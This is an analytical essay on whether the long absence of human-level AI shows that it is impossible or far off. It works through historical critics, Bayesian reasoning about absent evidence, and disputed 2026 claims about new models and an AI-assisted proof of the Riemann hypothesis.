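# Does the absence of human-level AI so far show that it is impossible or far off?

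## The argument from past failure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Some writers add conditions. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson, who studied AI forecasting for the funder Open Philanthropy, also requires that the program, or collection of programs, cost no more than a human doing the same work. A machine that matched people but cost a thousand times their wages would meet the first definition but not Davidson's.

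The ambition to build AGI is older than the term. In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed a two-month study for ten people at Dartmouth College the following summer. Their paper, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), started from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought one summer might bring a significant advance on at least one of these. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory, but they thought the main obstacle was their own inability to write good enough programs. Most accounts date the field of AI from that 1956 workshop, and Davidson describes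 AGI as one of the field's central aims ever since.

By 2026, researchers had been trying to build AGI for seventy years. The argument from past failure is that AGI is impossible or far off because it has not been built despite decades of effort.

### The premises

The impossibility version runs as follows:

1. Researchers have tried to build AGI since 1956.
2. They have not succeeded.
3. If AGI were possible, seventy years of trying would probably have produced it.
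4. Therefore AGI is probably impossible.

The distance version keeps premises 1 and 2 and continues differently:

3. A goal that has resisted seventy years of trying will probably resist for many decades more.
4. Therefore AGI is probably far off.

The argument's conclusion needs the word "probably" because "not yet" does not entail "never", since every invention was missing until somebody made it. Premise 1 does not specify how much of the seventy years' work aimed at general intelligence and how much at narrower products, and some people reject premise 2 because they think AGI has already arrived. Even a reader who grants both premises needs premise 3, which differs between the two versions of the argument. The impossibility version depends on how quickly people would have built AGI if it were possible, while the distance version depends on what the wait so far implies about the wait remaining.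 Someone who thinks that AGI is possible but was always going to take two centuries would reject the impossibility version but accept the conclusion of the distance version.

"Impossible" is also ambiguous. It can mean that no machine of any design could ever do what a human mind does, just as no machine can run forever without a source of energy, in which case the Dartmouth conjecture is false. It can also mean that such a machine could exist, but nobody will ever have the knowledge, money or computing power to build one. People who think AGI is decades away, by contrast, expect it to come and so have reason to prepare for it. All three views fit seventy years without AGI equally well, so choosing among them requires other evidence.

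### Dreyfus and alchemy

The best-known early statement of this argument is *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Dreyfus reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that each had dramatic early success and then ran into unexpected difficulty. A celebrated chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five US government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary, and Dreyfus judged translation the field's clearest failure.

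Dreyfus compared AI researchers with alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and took this as a sign that gold would follow. After several hundred years of fruitless work, the alchemists still would not accept that chemistry cannot turn lead into gold. AI researchers had argued that nobody had produced evidence of an insurmountable hurdle between their programs and human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their sentence as a fifteenth-century alchemist's defence of the philosopher's stone, changing little except the subject. He argued that a person who demands a proof of impossibility before giving up can go on forever. Anyone willing to accept empirical evidence, he wrote, "has only to look at the promises and the results".

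Dreyfus's conclusion was narrower than the impossibility version, though it sounds similar. He thought that human thinking relies on three abilities that nobody could reduce to the separate, definite steps of a digital computer: a background awareness that guides attention, a sense of what is essential in a situation, and a tolerance for ambiguity. He took the failures as evidence for this view. He expected intelligent machines, if they came, to be non-digital devices of an entirely different sort. In his comparison with alchemy, he noted that people did eventually get gold from lead, some three hundred years later, by working on the atomic nucleus. The alchemists' failure was therefore a poor reason to doubt that lead could be turned into gold, though it was a good reason to doubt their method.

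Even the claim about method went too far in places. Dreyfus put chess among the activities where digital computers could not advance far without human help, but in 1997 a digital computer, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion. This shows that a run of failures on a single problem can end without the different kind of machine that a critic thought necessary, though one such case does not refute his view of intelligence as a whole.

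### Lighthill and the British verdict

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which was deciding how much AI research to fund, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and corresponding. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973) divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, which he identified with building robots. He found respectable but disappointing results in automation and brain modelling, and little that was encouraging in the bridge category. He wrote that the general-purpose program, the field's "coveted long-term goal", "seems as remote as ever".

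Lighthill tried to explain the past failures as well as record them. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion": as a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows so fast that added computing power soon makes no difference. He observed that programs succeeded only when their makers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem. He reported a general view among students of this work that it was unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems in the 20th century, and he declined to speculate about anything later. His argument was therefore that such systems were far off, and it covered less than thirty years. The century did end without one, but his argument does not support the claim that human-level AI is impossible.

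The Science Research Council published the report together with responses from other scientists in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. One of them, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, objected that the supposed bridge was basic research whose own aim was to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. If he was right, Lighthill had criticised the work partly for failing to serve neighbouring fields. The report still did great damage. According to an overview in an online edition of the same volume, the British academic establishment, including the funding body, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and nobody attempted another major programme until 1982. This is a problem for the argument from past failure. During some of the years in which Britain did not produce AGI, few people there were in a position to pursue it, partly because an earlier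 verdict of failure had discouraged them.

### Recent sceptics

The same reasoning appears in current disputes about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected the arguments of people who downplay the danger in *AI Risk Skepticism*. They found frequent claims that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is hundreds or even thousands of years away, and other claims that it is impossible. Few of these claims rest only on the number of years that have passed without human-level AI. According to them, the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that researchers have neglected the hard work AGI requires in favour of practical applications, and that no clear path to AGI currently exists.

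Larson's complaint supports the conclusion that AGI is far off, but it also weakens the argument from past failure. If researchers have mostly worked on other things, the fact that they haven't built AGI is weaker evidence of how hard it is.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who oppose the sceptics, reply that much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago, and that the past is an unreliable guide to a technology that changes this fast. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives no reason to expect AGI soon, since progress that is hard to predict may also be slower than people hope.

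### Turing on "scientific induction"

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) examined this habit of thought before the field had a name. He considered objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love or doing something really new. He noted that people usually offered no support for such statements, and he suspected that they rested on "scientific induction", or generalising from observed cases. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly, made for one narrow purpose and limited in their behaviour, and concludes that machines must be like this.

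Turing thought people were generalising from an unrepresentative sample of machines. They had seen thousands, but most of these could store very little information, and he traced many of the machines' limitations to that. A generalisation from them does not carry over to a machine with a large memory. He compared the mistake to that of English children who have met plenty of people, all in the same country, and decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

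Attempts to build AGI have failed for seventy years, but the researchers of 1960 and 1990 worked with computers far weaker than today's. How strongly their failures count against the next attempt depends on whether it shares the feature that made them fail. Turing did not regard induction from past experience as foolish, and his own example of it was a burnt child who avoids the fire. A flaw in the sceptic's reasoning also does not show that machines will think, and Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view.

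### Two records

Dreyfus's phrase about promises and results combines two facts that are better considered separately. The first is that nobody has built AGI. The second is that people have announced dates for AGI, or for steps towards it, and the dates have passed. Herbert Simon's ten-year forecasts of 1957, with which Dreyfus opened his paper, are examples of the second.

The failure to build AGI and the failure of forecasts about it could each have happened without the other. If no AI researcher since 1956 had predicted a date, we would still not have AGI, but there would be no failed forecasts. If somebody had built AGI in 1990, Simon's generation would still have been wrong about the 1960s. The failure to build AGI is evidence about how hard it is, while the failed forecasts are mainly evidence about forecasters and a reason to discount the next confident date, whether or not AGI is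 near.

Lighthill separated the field's disappointing results from its failed predictions fairly well. He described the results first and treated the "lamentable failure" of inflated predictions as an added embarrassment, since those predictions went beyond what most researchers had expected. He allowed that it might be fairer to judge the field by its achievements alone. He included the old forecasts because respected scientists were still writing to him in 1972 to suggest that all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s, or machines more intelligent than people by 2000.

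### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

How much should a failure change someone's mind? Probability theory gives a way to work this out, and an everyday case shows the method.

A commuter hears a rumour of a bus strike and thinks there is a 20% chance that no buses are running. This is her prior, the probability she gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account. She then waits fifteen minutes and sees no bus. If there is a strike, she was certain to see none. If there is no strike, she had only a 10% chance of seeing none, because buses on her route are frequent. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Here it is 100% divided by 10%, which is 10.

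Now imagine a hundred mornings like this one. On 20 of them there is a strike, and she waits in vain every time. On the other 80 the buses run, and she waits in vain on 8. So she waits in vain on 28 mornings, and 20 of those are strike days. Her posterior, the probability of a strike once she has taken the empty road into account, is 20/28, or about 71%. Odds give the same answer faster:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

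Her prior odds on a strike are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 4, which is again 71%.

Suppose instead that buses on her route are erratic, and even on a normal day she would see none in fifteen minutes 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.25, and the same wait raises her probability of a strike only from 20% to about 24%. The result also depends on her prior. If the rumour was so weak that she started at 1%, a fifteen-minute wait without a bus on the frequent route would raise her probability to about 9%.

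AGI will arrive once or not at all, so its probability can't be measured by counting how often it occurs over many trials. The probabilities in this debate are therefore degrees of belief, as Davidson says of his own, but they follow the same arithmetic as frequencies. He gives the example of two forecasting rules. Under the first, the chance that AGI would not have been developed by 2020 was 50%, and under the second it was 25%. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who initially gave the rules equal weight should now give two-thirds of the weight to the first.

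In this analogy, "AGI is impossible" corresponds to the strike, and seventy years without AGI to the fifteen-minute wait. If AGI is impossible, the failure to build it was certain. Premise 3 of the impossibility version amounts to the claim that seventy years without AGI would be surprising if AGI were possible, just as a fifteen-minute wait would be surprising if frequent buses were running. For anyone who thinks AGI is possible but very hard, the situation is more like the erratic route, where a long wait is only weak evidence of a strike. The distance version is about how much longer to expect to wait, given the wait so far. The commuter would face that question even if she knew that the buses were running.

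## Whether human-level AI is still absent, and how much of it has been reached

People disagree about whether AGI has arrived, whereas the commuter waiting for her bus could see whether one had come. Premise 2 of the argument from past failure is that researchers have not succeeded, and two well-known executives contradicted it in September 2026.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for journalists, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He guessed that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then wrote that "AGI has arrived". Neither is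 a disinterested judge, since Brockman was promoting his own product and Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

Neither of them named a definition or a test. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a society of AGI researchers, compared Astra's published results with the tests proposed since Turing's imitation game. Some are practical, such as the Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the Employment Test, in which a machine must do the jobs that people do for pay. The society found that no test is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the abilities that the tests cover. For the imitation game, it had to cite evidence from earlier GPT models.

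The available results are uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Scores below 100% make it hard to say that Astra can do virtually anything a person can, but they do not by themselves show that it is less capable than people, who would also fail some of these tasks.

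Brockman also boasted of Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation that puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions. The system has to work out by acting what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize published two scores for the same Astra model, 62.7% and 99.9%, obtained with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each situation to the model and carries its moves back. The standard harness treats every company's model alike. The second preserves Astra's reasoning from one request to the next, so the model can build on what it has already worked out.

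The lower score is better for comparing Astra with rival models, but the higher one is arguably fairer for comparing it with people, who remember their own thoughts between moves. The AGI Society notes that Astra also needed fewer moves than ARC Prize's median human player on 96% of levels. Even so, ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI and warned against reading a perfect score on its benchmark as proof of AGI.

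Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. He is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions of AGI. OpenAI has described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She does not think Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition against which to judge it. But the lack of a stable definition is an equally good reason not to conclude that AGI is still absent.

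At the end of 2024, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a sceptic, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks, some within reach of ordinary people and some only of exceptional ones. They agreed that a system that could do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. The day before Astra's release, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complained that machines still make things up and still cannot write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The first complaint is stronger evidence that human-level AI is still absent, because ordinary people mostly avoid making things up, while few could write such a novel.

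### Definitions on which AGI is already here

Some researchers thought AGI had arrived well before Astra. In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, *Does AI Already Have Human-Level Intelligence?*, which answered yes. They argued that general intelligence means enough breadth across subjects and depth within them, and that people should judge machines by the same kind of behaviour they use to judge one another's intelligence. They considered it unfair to require a machine to be competent at everything, since no human is.

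Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that they based it on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas distinguishes generality from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

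Two people who championed AGI long before the companies did disagree that AI has reached human level. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet, and would learn and reason better than people while having read far less. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first remark is an odd objection to a claim of human-level ability, since the claim means that the system can do what a capable human does. Bach wants the machine to learn efficiently as well as perform well, and many definitions leave out efficient learning.

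The table sorts these definitions by what each implies in late 2026.

| What counts as AGI | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Handling open-ended tasks without direct training for them (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Present since about 2023 | Language models already did this |
| Enough breadth and depth, judged as we judge people (Chen and colleagues) | Present, in their view | No human is competent at everything either |
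| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Undecided | Published tests cover only a sample of such work |
| Being "generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI elsewhere) | Undecided | No agreed way to measure it |
| Doing virtually any cognitive task as well as a human | Absent on present evidence | Uneven scores, and some abilities remain untested |
| Learning and reasoning better than people from far less reading (Bach) | Absent | Today's models train on vast amounts of text |

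Anyone who argues from past failure therefore has to choose one definition and keep it. On the two loosest definitions, the long run of failures has ended, so the argument no longer applies. If AGI means matching humans at virtually any cognitive task, premise 2 still holds. It would be a mistake to tighten the definition after each advance and then count all seventy years as failures to meet the newest version. Musser notes that the field used to move the boundary between human and machine with every advance to keep the two apart, and that the leading companies now try to remove it.

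### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Two months after Astra's release, a mathematical result sharpened the dispute. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied what is now called the zeta function. Its zeros, the inputs at which its value is zero, are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Apart from some that are easy to find, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane. The Riemann hypothesis is that these all lie exactly on the strip's centre line. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for 167 years, and many other theorems depend on it.

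On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis," he wrote, as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude is Anthropic's AI model. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, but published no proof in English.

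Volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the code within a day. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct and gives these reasons. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis whose wording specialists had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of those checkers have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

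These checks address the main ways a computer proof can fail, such as proving a slightly different statement or exploiting a bug in one checker. According to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre*, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately examined all 175,187 modules of the code and the axioms behind the theorems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved after the checks. That listing is weak evidence about the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

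The proof is strong evidence of what a first-rate mathematician and an AI system can do together, but weaker evidence of what the system could do alone, because it is hard to say how much of the achievement was Claude's. Alpöge chose the line of attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogue of the hypothesis in an easier field. Stepanov's technique depends on a kind of calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps, writes that near the end it "far outpaced me", and admits that he is not yet expert in the parts it produced.

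The speed surprised people who followed the subject closely. Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that in August Claude could not prove the hypothesis, though it made significant progress on a related problem. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edges of the strip. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had not expected to see even this weaker result in his lifetime. He called the November result "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

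### Musk's reading and LeCun's

On 22 November Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes this post and a longer one by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang argued that raw intelligence is no longer the main thing keeping AI from surpassing people in other fields. He thinks the remaining limits are specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experimentation.

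Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk the same day in a post that NDTV (2026) reproduced. He wrote that if this is superintelligence, it is a strange kind. He said that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice and companies have billions of hours of recorded driving. He added that no robot can come close to what an eight-year-old does without prior training.

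Readers replied that the 17-year-old has had seventeen years of practice at seeing and moving, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Both replies are fair and weaken LeCun's comparison of training times, but the gap he pointed to remains, because a car that drives well in some places still can't adapt to driving in a foreign country as an ordinary driver can. A stricter defender of AGI might answer that robots are irrelevant, since the usual definition covers only cognitive tasks. That answer works better for a robot's hands than for driving, because much of what makes driving difficult is understanding what other people on the road are about to do.

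Musk and LeCun are also talking about different things. An AI can be superintelligent in one subject without being AGI, as chess computers have been for decades. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a possible world in which AI models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics may suit machines unusually well, because a program like Lean can immediately check whether a system's argument works, and no such program exists for wedding plans.

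The proof also fell short of what mathematicians expect from one another. When Alpöge tried to have the argument written out for human readers, the result was more than 250,000 pages long, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people some understanding.

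A mathematician's job includes at least finding out what is true and explaining why. On the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude did better than any person at the first and much worse than a competent graduate student at the second. The lack of a good explanation may be temporary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts have already explained OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

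### Why "not yet" leaves out too much

If AGI is still absent under the cognitive-task definition, then seventy years of work have not produced it, but AI systems now help to prove theorems that nobody had been able to prove. Together, these facts are more informative than the absence alone, and they can count against the conclusion that AGI is impossible or far off.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that AGI had a 50% chance of still being absent in 2026 if extending today's methods is enough to reach it, and was certain to be absent if extending them is not enough. Its absence then favours "not enough" by a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who began with even odds would move to 67% for "not enough".

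Including the Riemann proof changes the result. Suppose that, with AGI still missing, the chance of such a proof by 2026 was 40% if today's methods are enough and 5% if they are not. The chance of the whole record is then 50% × 40% = 20% on the first hypothesis and 100% × 5% = 5% on the second. The likelihood ratio is now 4 in favour of "enough", so the same person ends at 20% for "not enough" instead of 67%. Both calculations include the failure to reach AGI, but the earlier one left out the proof, which is the stronger evidence under these assumptions.

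This result depends on the 5% estimate. Someone who thinks, as LeCun does, that mathematics is a separate talent with little bearing on general intelligence might say that the proof was 40% likely under either hypothesis. The proof would then leave the probability at 67%.

There is also a danger of choosing the evidence after the fact, since in any year an enthusiast can pick something AI has just learned to do and say it was the sign to watch for. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less open to this suspicion than most results. Understanding AI reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, said after the proof that people had named this result in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A fair account also has to include the disappointments. Someone who thought today's methods were enough for AGI should have expected cars that drive anywhere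 by now, and their absence is some evidence against that view.

### How far and how fast

Two measures give a rough idea of recent progress. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its January 2026 table, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, was at least 16 hours, and METR calls measurements beyond that point unreliable with its current tasks. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to Astra's 97.6% in September 2026, although Epoch AI corrected the set of problems in between.

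Neither measure has a defined level that counts as AGI. A model that can handle a two-day task is not twice as close to human ability as one that can handle a one-day task, and a score of 97.6% on a set of mathematics problems does not mean that a model has 97.6% of a mathematician's ability. To judge how far away AGI is from the progress so far, someone has to estimate how much progress it requires in total.

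In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, reported what he heard from people he met with long experience in AI. He asked them how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a fraction of the distance to human-level ability. The typical answer was 5 to 10%, and most of them had noticed no acceleration.

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years. For 10%, that is 200 years, of which 180 remain, and for 5%, it is 400 years, of which 380 remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably two to four centuries away. His method is more careful than arguing from past failure alone, because it also counts what researchers achieved. He also asked experts about a past they had seen themselves, in a subject they know well, rather than about the future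 of a whole field.

The weakest assumption is that the pace stays steady. If a subfield covers 2% of the distance in one decade and 4% in the next, its experts would correctly report 6% in twenty years, and at a constant pace the rest would take more than three centuries. But if the pace keeps doubling every decade, the subfield covers another 8%, 16% and 32% in the next three decades, bringing the total to 62%, and finishes in the decade after that, less than forty years after the experts' report. Hanson's respondents mostly denied that progress was speeding up, which answers this objection for the years before 2012 but doesn't rule out a later change of pace.

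His sample was also small and informal, consisting of people he happened to meet. The experts could know what their subfield had achieved since 1992, but the fraction depends just as much on what was still missing, and they could only guess at that because nobody had yet built human-level AI. Even a leading expert's guess can be badly wrong. In October 2026 Tao guessed that people and machines together would not prove the Riemann hypothesis before about 2050, but Alpöge announced the proof the following month.

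It is also unclear how to combine the subfields. If AGI needs human-level ability in all of them, the date depends on the slowest one, and Hanson's typical answer may even be too optimistic. But the method treats the subfields as independent. An expert in one subfield in 2012 had no way to account for progress that would come from another. Since then, improvements to language models have advanced translation, programming and mathematics together.

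### The first-step fallacy

All these estimates assume that past progress was progress towards AGI. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, doubted this in the 1960s. He thought optimism about AI rested on what he called the first-step fallacy: people treated a limited early success as a first step and assumed that more steps of the same kind would lead to the goal. Dreyfus took up the idea in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), where he remarked that climbing a hill gives people no reason to think they will reach the sky if they keep going.

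In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed the same mistake first of four. She described it as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had greeted Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. In her view, they overlooked the obstacle of common sense, the vast and mostly unspoken knowledge of how the world works that people use in everything they do.

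Deep Blue supports her point. It could only play chess, and nobody built a more general intelligence by extending it. Its victory in 1997 was impressive, but the program had covered almost none of the distance to AGI.

Still, some successes are steps toward human-level AI, and the fallacy lies in assuming that a given success is one. One test is whether the same system also does well at tasks unlike the one that made it famous. Deep Blue fails this test completely. Astra does much better, since one model works on mathematics, software and operating a computer, and scored well in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3. This is some evidence that work on current systems will lead further toward human-level AI than work on chess did. It is not conclusive, because all of these tasks take place on a screen and most have a clear measure of success, while LeCun's examples come from the physical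 world.

The fallacy also weakens Hanson's case for pessimism. An expert who says that her subfield has covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI assumes, as the optimist does, that there is only one route and that her subfield is on it. If the methods of 1992 to 2012 led nowhere near AGI, their slow progress is weak evidence of how long a different method will take.

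## When not finding something is evidence that it is not there

Not finding something can be evidence that it is not there, but in many cases it is little or no evidence, and it can be hard to tell which cases these are. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a quick way to dismiss the argument from past failure, but it ignores the difference between these cases. If it were literally true, seventy years without AGI would give nobody any reason to doubt that AGI is possible.

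### A slogan from geology

In the 1890s, most British geologists believed that glaciers had carried erratics, boulders that do not match the rock around them. But Henry Howorth suggested in *Nature* in 1894 that Danish pirates had used some of England's erratics as anchors and left them behind. If a huge glacier had brought them, he asked, where was its terminal moraine, the debris that builds up at a glacier's front edge? Thomas Sheppard answered in 1895 that there was already a candidate. He added that the lack of a moraine would not mean there had been no ice sheet, and quoted the geologist Dugald Bell: "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". This is the earliest known appearance of the phrase.

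Bell did not treat his remark as a universal rule. In 1897 he opposed the theory that floating ice had dropped the boulders when the land was under the sea. He argued that a sea that high should have left traces in innumerable places, but people had found very few. He also rejected the suggestion that later glaciers had removed them, because although a single moraine might easily be missing, it was hard to explain the absence of nearly all the traces a sea would have left.

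A person under a tin roof who hears nothing can conclude that it is not raining, because rain on tin is loud. She can't conclude anything about the weather on Jupiter from the silence, because she would hear nothing whatever the weather there. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, reports the philosopher Douglas Walton's rule that such an inference is good if the person can truthfully add, "If it were so, I would have evidence of it," and bad if she can't. The rule fits these two cases, but in most scientific questions the evidence would not be certain to turn up, only more or less likely to.

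### Missing fossils

The philosopher Elliott Sober applied the law of likelihood to these intermediate cases. According to this law, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. His main example was whether two living species have a common ancestor. If they do, an expedition is more likely to find a fossil of an animal intermediate between them, so finding one is evidence for a common ancestor.

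But then not finding one has to be evidence against it. On each hypothesis, the chances of finding and not finding the fossil add up to 100%, so

P(found | common ancestor) > P(found | no common ancestor)

is true exactly when

P(not found | common ancestor) < P(not found | no common ancestor).

Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, uses the term "risk principle" for the idea that an experiment that has a chance of supporting a hypothesis must also have a chance of counting against it. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false if taken literally.

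However, finding something and not finding it can differ greatly in strength as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expedition has a 2% chance of finding an intermediate fossil if the species share an ancestor and a 0.1% chance if they don't. Finding the fossil favours a common ancestor by a likelihood ratio of 20. Not finding it favours separate ancestors by 99.9/98, or about 1.02, which is negligible. If a more thorough expedition had a 90% chance of finding the fossil given a common ancestor, not finding it would favour separate ancestors by about 10. Failing to observe something is always some evidence against a hypothesis that made the observation more likely, but it is strong evidence only if the hypothesis made the observation very likely.

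It also matters whether we know that something never existed or have only failed to find it. If evolution moves in small steps, intermediate animals must have lived between two species that share an ancestor, so proof that none ever lived would refute the hypothesis. Failing to find their fossils is much weaker evidence, because most animals leave no fossil and expeditions miss most of the fossils there are. Palaeontologists had found no coelacanth fossils from after the Cretaceous period and believed the fish had died out, until somebody caught a live one off South Africa in 1938.

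Stephens reaches the same result by asking how a person should revise her prior, and he gives three conditions for it. She must not already be certain that the thing exists. The evidence must be more likely if it exists than if it doesn't, given everything else she knows. Clean snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but not if a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks. She must also have looked, since a person who stays indoors will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. For AGI, looking corresponds to trying to build it, so a year without AGI is not evidence against it if nobody tried that year.

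### Strevens on disagreement about the odds

Sober thought that people who use the slogan mean that absence of evidence is usually weak evidence of absence. Strevens noted that statisticians wear the slogan on T-shirts, and wondered why they would advertise something they knew to be false. He suggested they mean that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence. Evidence is objective, in this sense, to the extent that people agree on the probabilities that determine its strength.

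In the fossil case, everyone agrees that an expedition will find no intermediate if none ever lived. The chance of finding none if they did live depends on where the animals lived, what ate them, how they might have fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists agree that a failed search is evidence against the animal's existence, but they disagree about how strong that evidence is because they weigh these possibilities differently. They can't settle whether the animal never existed or they haven't looked hard enough. Finding a fossil would settle the question, because it could not exist without the animal.

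AGI has the same asymmetry. One working system would prove that AGI is possible to anyone who accepted that the system qualified, but a failed attempt to build one doesn't prove that AGI is impossible. People who disagree about how hard AGI is will also disagree about how much a failure means.

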